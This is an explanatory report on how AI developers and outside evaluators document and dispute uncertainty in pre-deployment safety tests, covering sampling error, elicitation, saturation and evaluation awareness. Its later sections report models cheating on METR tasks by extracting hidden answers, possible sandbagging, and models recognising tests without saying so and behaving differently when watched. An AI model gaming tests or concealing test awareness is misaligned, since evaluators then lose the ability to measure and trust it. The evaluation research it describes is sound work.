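# How uncertainty is documented and contested in pre-deployment AI safety evaluations

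## From test result to release decision: the documents and the steps

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour that a developer runs to decide whether to release the model and on what conditions. Developers run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available. These models may be able to help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and may act in ways that nobody intended. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish reports on the tests alongside their main releases. Much in these reports is uncertain, and outside evaluators, researchers and regulators sometimes reach different conclusions from the developer.

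Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as skill in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers can use the results in a cycle of testing, fixing problems and retesting before they decide on release.

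### From a score to a decision

In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether its model, Heron, would let an unskilled person break into a company's computer network. The developer's published policy describes that ability in words as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. A written description can't be scored directly, so engineers build a substitute test of 100 practice break-ins on simulated networks and agree beforehand that 60 successes will count as a warning. Heron succeeds 63 times, so the developer classifies it as above the threshold. The policy then calls for a filter on requests for help with attacks, monitoring of accounts and tighter security around the model's files. After engineers check how well the filter works, the company's executives decide whether to release Heron with the filter, restrict it to vetted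 customers, delay it while the engineers improve the filter, or withhold it.

If Heron had scored 57, the developer could have declared it below the threshold. It could also have decided that Heron should have the safeguards anyway, because 57 is close to 60 and an attacker with better tools might get more out of the model. The second option is a precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as above a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it.

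OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the same chain as a formal procedure. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the scores and any observations that affect how to interpret them into a Capabilities Report, which they send to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model.

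For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

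Scores alone do not determine the classification at any point in this procedure. OpenAI says the determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how robust the tests are. It also treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better prompts and tools. A score below the threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a score above it. The group also considers the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already deployed, so the same capability could call for different safeguards at different times.

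OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, shows how much discretion a company keeps over release after it has classified a model. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that, after further evaluations, it believed Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

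The 2025 framework is blunter about the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework and had paused a significant number of Astra-related workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The Critical label was thus accompanied by a delay to some work, extra safeguards and then a release, all within about a month. A reader would probably not have predicted that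 sequence from the label and the 2025 text alone.

### The documents

A developer sets out its rules for getting from test results to a release decision in a safety framework, a public policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. With each model, it publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card) that covers the tests, the safeguards and the safety conclusions. In a risk report, which is longer and not tied to one launch, the developer argues how much risk its models pose overall.

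Anthropic publishes both kinds of report. Its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a card accompanies every release and describes whether and how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Risk reports follow their own schedule. The August 2026 edition covers Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Readers need both documents for the full argument about risk from these models.

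Today's system cards for frontier models grew out of the model card, a much shorter document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a paper first posted in 2018 and published in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short, readable notes on what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued that documentation should cover whole systems, because risk arises where data, model and product meet. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, which covered the dangers of a single general-purpose model and the steps the company had taken against them.

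The term "system card" still covers quite different documents. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed the industry in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards on frontier models. Meta had a library of 22, many of which explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Google mostly used model cards, and Microsoft issued "Transparency Notes". No common standard governed content or format, and the researchers expected this to confuse people comparing products.

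Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. The thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. A precautionary classification can therefore stay in place with less public argument over whether the model has crossed the threshold.

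OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a model rated Critical must also have them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI overview from November 2026, groups the company's protections by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

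Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind dates to 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels below them. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lower levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but has not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its risk assessment, which separates deciding that a risk is tolerable from assessing how capable a model is.

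### Inside one system card

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: tests against the thresholds of the Responsible Scaling Policy, cyber abilities, safeguards and harmlessness, the safety of the model as an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own), alignment, model welfare, and general capabilities. Only part of this is relevant to whether the model is too dangerous to release. The long capabilities section, for example, consists mostly of scores on coding, science and office work.

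Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds), but they have different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those domains, and Anthropic limits direct access to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic considers these its strongest models so far in cyber abilities, so it set Fable 5.1's filters with a wide margin, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. The release decision was thus a choice about which safeguards to apply for which users, and a single set of test results had to support both sets of safeguards.

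Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside organizations also took part in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran its own tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, helped design virology tests. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data and graded the model's attempts to design RNA sequences. Readers who see an outside organization described as "involved" in an evaluation therefore still need to know whether it wrote the test, ran it or graded the results.

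The version of the model tested also matters. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and they often keep a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A refusal counts as a failure on a capability test, so the ordinary version can look less capable than it is. Anthropic's summary of its threshold tests says that all of them used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But its description of the chemical and biological tests, a few pages later, says that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which red-teamers generally used too. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative and judges that the difference does not overturn its conclusions. That may well be right, but the two passages conflict as written, and someone who read only the summary would be wrong about which snapshots Anthropic tested.

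### Precision, measurement and judgement

One result in the card shows that a score alone can leave a model's risk level unclear. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an influence campaign as an agent. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning models now score too high on it for it to separate safe levels from dangerous ones. It also measured success against simulated people instead of real ones.

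People can question how precise such a result is. Heron succeeded in 63 of 100 attempts, but if the test were repeated it might succeed in 58, which is on the other side of the threshold. Real margins can be even narrower. On one long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for notable capability. How much that difference of 0.01 means depends on how many attempts the model made and how the graders awarded points.

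There is also doubt about whether the test measured what matters. A model might always persuade simulated people and fail with real ones, or the reverse. Running the influence test a thousand more times would give a very precise success rate with simulated people, but it would not show how well the model persuades real ones.

Two reviewers can accept the same score and the same list of flaws in the test, and still disagree on whether to judge the model below the threshold, call the result inconclusive, or apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic has handled such doubt in more than one way. On help with known chemical and biological weapons, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed. On manipulation, it recorded a score in the threshold range and called the result "inconclusive". The cases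 are not quite parallel, since the first concerns a whole body of evidence and the second a single test. But even with a better-designed test, Anthropic would still have had to choose between the two responses if doubt remained.

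## Sampling error and scoring choices: how precise the reported numbers are

Heron's 63 successes in 100 practice break-ins, against a warning line of 60, were partly a matter of chance. Statisticians call such chance variation sampling error. They measure it with the standard error, which describes how far a measured rate typically lies from the rate the model would show over endless attempts. For a success rate p, measured in n independent attempts, the standard error is approximately

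√(p(1 − p)/n)

For Heron, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37/100), or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With a reasonably large sample, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so Heron's runs from 54% to 72%. The 60% warning line is well inside that range, and would also be well inside the range for a score of 57%. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts. Heron would need to score 63% over about 1,000 attempts for the whole interval to be above 60%.

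Results on question-and-answer tests of language models still rarely included error bars when Miller (2024) explained how to compute them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool. The score then estimates the model's skill on the whole pool, so standard statistical methods for experiments apply.

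### Related questions and small tests

The formula assumes independent attempts, but questions in a test often come in related groups. Suppose Heron made its 100 attempts on ten simulated networks, ten on each. If all the attempts on a network succeeded or failed together, the 100 attempts would give only as much information as ten independent attempts, and the standard error would be about 15 points. Most real tests fall between full independence and this extreme.

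Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For each pair of questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. The analyst then adds up these products, divides the sum by n², and adds the square of the simple standard error. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was about three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. No fixed correction would work for both tests, so a reader needs to know how the test's designers grouped the questions.

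Asking each question several times makes a score more precise, but only to a limited extent. In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty varies evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from which questions are in the test, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

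A difference between two models is easier to detect when both answer the same questions, because subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variation in difficulty. Even so, in another of Miller's examples, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

Tests of advanced abilities are often much smaller than that, because expert questions are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual formula is unreliable below a few hundred questions. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which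 works better for small samples, or Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a starting assumption about plausible values.

Later work addresses noise in individual answers and in grading. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same prompt under different random settings. A single response matched the majority 92.5% of the time, so a test that asks once would misclassify roughly one prompt in thirteen. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for computing intervals on small tests, including those graded by another AI model. The paper includes no user study and leaves open whether people would still ignore the uncertainty when making decisions.

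### Zero harmful answers

The desired result in a safety test is often zero, such as no harmful answers to several hundred dangerous requests. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero harmful answers in 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the true rate.

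*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound in 1983 and applies it to AI testing. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.57%. That would be low for a model that receives a hundred dangerous requests a year, but for one that receives a million, even a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 harmful answers.

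Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the factor is only about 1.3. For rates around one in 100,000, her formula implies that it would take about 140,000 clean prompts to halve the odds of the higher rate. She doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological harm is that rare, since the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured, and she doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless.

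The bound also depends on the trials being independent, and 300 rewordings of one request aren't independent trials. It also depends on how the graders define a harmful answer. A grader who counts borderline answers will find a higher rate, and a test of the same size can then give more information about that rate.

### Three completions in ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a version of that Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI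 cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or snapshot, of the same model succeeded in six of ten.

With only ten attempts per version, the exact Clopper-Pearson method is a better way to compute the interval. For three completions in ten, the lower limit is the success rate at which three or more completions would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 7%. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen equally rarely, about 65%. For six in ten, the limits are about 26% and 88%. Both intervals include 45%, so the results are consistent with both versions having that true success rate. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary, but the Wilson intervals, 11–60% and 31–83%, also overlap.

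Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so the counts should be compared directly. Together, the two versions finished nine of their 20 attempts. Chance alone would split those nine completions at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The counts therefore establish neither an improvement nor equal ability. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%. That would have been a much larger experiment, since each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

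AISI wrote that the newer checkpoint gave stronger cyber results, and it had more evidence for this than these counts. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI's statement accurately describes what it observed, but it is unclear how much of the difference would last over many more attempts.

The number of steps completed is more informative than a count of finished attacks. The April version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. But a model stuck at one step usually can't reach the next, so ten attempts don't amount to 320 independent trials. AISI's charts also show a shaded band from the worst run to the best, which readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval. Adding runs can only widen this band or leave it unchanged, whereas it generally narrows a confidence interval.

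All of these attempts were on one network, so they provide little evidence of how the success rate varies across other companies' networks. The same problem affects the ten attempts on each of Heron's networks, except that here there is only one network.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research, summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually a larger share of shorter ones. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep running.

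Time horizon estimates tend to have wide intervals. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The intervals get wider as models improve, because test suites contain few very long tasks. AISI computes a similar horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% success instead of 50%, and has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without failures on the longest tasks, AISI can't determine where the model's success rate begins to fall, so the upper end of the interval for its horizon is very high.

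AISI limited each of those tasks to 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this understated what the models could do. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable between models, but the reported horizon partly reflects AISI's choice of limit.

The choice of scoring rule had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

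| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Each method has advantages and drawbacks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model didn't do the task as set, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't demonstrate. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

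The standard method gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring cheating differently raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. The interval covers only chance variation under one scoring rule, so someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would seriously underestimate how uncertain the result was.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. The model's rank among other models also depends on the method; the 11.3-hour figure puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the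 long-term trend in AI capabilities, so it did not need to choose one of the three figures.

Cheating can also have a much smaller effect. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the Claude Opus 4.6 system card after a better detection method found three more instances of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions. The score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### A biology trial with two fair readings

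Counting successes is harder still when measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their other resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant randomised trial of laboratory skills in 153 people with little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

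The participants worked without guidance over eight weeks on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

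The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the observed rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

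Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI access helps at all is 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

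The trial can fairly be read as showing either "no significant difference" or "possible uplift". The main result showed no benefit, and both intervals include 1, the value at which AI makes no difference. But both intervals also extend to more than a twofold increase, and the pooled estimate leans towards a benefit. A non-significant result means that the data wouldn't be surprising if AI had no effect, but the same data could also be unsurprising if AI had a substantial effect. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether these models help novices.

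The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a planned result because the researchers turned to it after the main analysis proved uninformative. The other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar estimates. Even the upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Intervals and sample sizes in system cards

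Miller recommended reporting test scores with the number of questions and the standard error. Even without a standard error, the number of attempts lets a reader compute a rough interval, as with AISI's ten attempts. In 2025, Bowyer and colleagues wrote that language model evaluations rarely quantified their statistical uncertainty. They were describing evaluations in general, and the rate may differ for system cards.

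The Claude Opus 4.6 card gives a sample size for at least one of its checks. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability). If a check of 1,000 independent transcripts found no cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 0.3%. But Anthropic drew this sample from several versions of the model, including two that were only partly trained, so any rate would describe the mixture and not necessarily the released version.

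A score's decimal places are a poor guide to its precision. The same card's list of corrections includes a change from 70.7% to 70.6% on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a score of about 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points, 14 times the size of that correction. The reporting error was worth fixing, but a difference of 0.1 points between two models would mean very little.

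Anthropic has since published recommendations for building safety evaluations, in a post that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. It asks developers to define what they want to measure before they test, to report uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise, and to document the test configuration well enough for others to reproduce the results.

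In the post, Anthropic also warns that small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are ordered, can change results. It recommends checking AI graders against human experts. This check is needed even when a developer reports an interval, because an interval computed only from an AI grader's scores doesn't account for systematic grading errors.

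## Whether a test measured what the model can and would do

More practice break-ins would narrow the interval around Heron's 63%, but they wouldn't correct the estimate if the engineers had given Heron poor tools or tested an old copy of it. Mistakes like these cause what statisticians call bias, an error that pushes every attempt in the same direction and so doesn't average out.

Bias can affect tests of both ability and propensity. Ability tests measure what a model can do when someone works hard to make it succeed, and propensity tests measure what it tends to do when nobody pushes it towards a particular action. Heron's break-ins test ability. Watching whether Heron attacks a network that its user never mentioned would test propensity. A model may be skilled at hacking but not hack unasked, so engineers can't infer its propensity from its skill or rule out the skill because it behaves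 well.

### Better tools, higher scores

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, sometimes by a wide margin. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test. The Naptime project then ran the same model with a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

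Anthropic found a smaller gap in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take an expert about eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just under the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, well past the 40-hour mark. These are best results, not averages, so they show what the model can do on a good run.

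Extra effort doesn't always help. On a set of real programming problems, prompting the same model to be more thorough raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, it scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting and 62.7% at the next setting down. No standard correction would turn a score from ordinary elicitation into one from the best possible elicitation.

A developer can still report how the failures happened. When METR tested o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious. In some, the model didn't use the tools correctly. If the same share of Heron's 37 failures were spurious, better tools might turn up to 26 of them into successes and raise its score from 63% to 89%. That is a best case, since Heron could still fail for other reasons once the tools worked.

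Scores at several levels of effort are also useful because they show whether performance is still rising as effort increases. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. These scores cover only the settings the developer tried, so they can't show how the model would perform with a tool that nobody has built yet.

Sometimes a developer knows that its elicitation failed. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could undermine safety testing, and reported that the model was "clearly under-elicited" in that test. The company had little confidence in the result and no replacement test ready. Disclosing this is more useful to readers than a low score alone would have been.

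### Scores from another version

A score can also come from a version of the model that the public never uses. OpenAI's system card for o1 puzzled readers because it showed o1 often doing worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He said the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way.

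In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi writes that the explanation appeared on social media, not in the card. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. His title overstates what his evidence shows, since Roon's remarks concerned only some of the tests and thezvi assumed that METR had tested the final version. But readers could not have told from the card which results applied to that version.

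Roon also argued that the tests were meant to certify that the model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. That purpose makes the mismatch worse, because a weaker checkpoint is likely to make a model look safer, and a safety test should err toward overstating risk. In the card, OpenAI correctly called its results a lower bound on the potential risks but didn't indicate how far above that bound the released model might be.

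Earlier versions of a model can be better than later ones at some tasks. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. It used the highest score from any snapshot in its assessment. Because chance affects each score, the highest of several tends to be a little too high, but overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it.

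Developers assessing propensity need to know how the released version behaves, which the highest score does not show. They can repeat a sample of the tests on that version and publish both sets of results. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

A different dispute arose in June 2025, when OpenAI released o3-pro, its o3 model with more computing time for each answer. OpenAI published no separate system card and referred readers to the one for o3, because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time, it should have said so. Other critics wanted to see o3-pro's own scores, which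 they presumed would differ from o3's.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for relying on o3's results, since they are informative about o3-pro, which uses the same weights, and more testing takes time from other work. Whether those results are enough depends on how close o3 came to a threshold. OpenAI applied roughly this reasoning two months later, when it released GPT-5 and a "pro" setting that uses extra computing in parallel. It treated safety results for the ordinary setting as strong proxies and did not repeat those tests. But it ran its biology tests on the pro setting, because extra computing can raise scores and the ordinary setting was already near the High threshold. OpenAI could have settled much of the o3-pro dispute by publishing a similar explanation, along with o3's distance from each threshold.

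### When the test is too easy

Saturation makes a strong model look weaker than it is. If Heron and a much stronger model both complete all 100 practice break-ins, they get the same score, so the test doesn't show how much their abilities differ.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cybersecurity tests. The model scored about 100% on one of them, Cybench, but Anthropic counted a problem as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would solve 96% of problems by that rule. The score therefore doesn't show that the model is reliable, or how much harder the problems could get before it failed. The model scored 66% on CyberGym, where Anthropic counted only one attempt, so "saturated" seems a loose description of that test. Anthropic's staff had also seen abilities in their own trials that neither test captured.

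Saturation also causes a problem for tests tied to thresholds. Anthropic designs most of these tests so that a low score shows the model is below the threshold, while a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule out that the model has reached it. On one set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, above the cutoff of 0.60, but taking this as proof that it could replace a researcher would overestimate it. It would also be possible to underestimate the model by treating a score near the top of an easy test as the limit of its ability. Because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests of AI research, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of its own staff.

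The most informative results to publish come from tasks the model still fails. In one task, Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler, a program that translates code, for an unfamiliar programming language. It passed 98.2% of the basic checks but only 65.8% of the complex ones. Anthropic had set the threshold at 90% and estimated that reaching it on the complex checks represented about 40 hours of human work. The results at least show that this test was hard enough to reach the limit of the model's ability.

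### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness by counting how often the model mentions testing in its answers or reasoning, or by showing it conversations and asking which are tests. AISI did both for three Anthropic models, with different results.

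| Share of cases in which the model ... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentioned that it was in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| picked the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| identified a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6, the newest model, was the best at recognising tests when asked, although the first row alone would suggest that evaluation awareness had fallen sharply. Anthropic, which published these figures in the card, concluded that the model could distinguish tests from real use but was "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

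The recognition figures also need careful interpretation. A model that guesses will pick the test from a pair of conversations half the time, and knowing that one of them is a test makes the task easier than noticing a test unprompted. The 45.5% figure would be easier to interpret with the rate at which the model mistakes real conversations for tests. If that rate were also 45.5%, the model would be unable to tell tests from real conversations when shown one at a time.

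Two outside evaluators drew different conclusions about what they could usefully report. AISI found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged AI safety research and published this result with a warning that evaluation awareness might have affected it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received two early checkpoints in late January 2026. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Such mentions were rare in AISI's tests and frequent in Apollo's, which suggests that their rate depends heavily on the test.

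Anthropic tried to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on similar prompts that didn't. They used the difference to suppress the activity associated with testing, and suppressed unrelated patterns as a control. In simulated conversations, suppressing one of the four testing-related patterns they tried produced a moderate rise in bad behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects. This may mean the model would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test could be part of how the model spots harmful requests, in which case it would do the same in real use.

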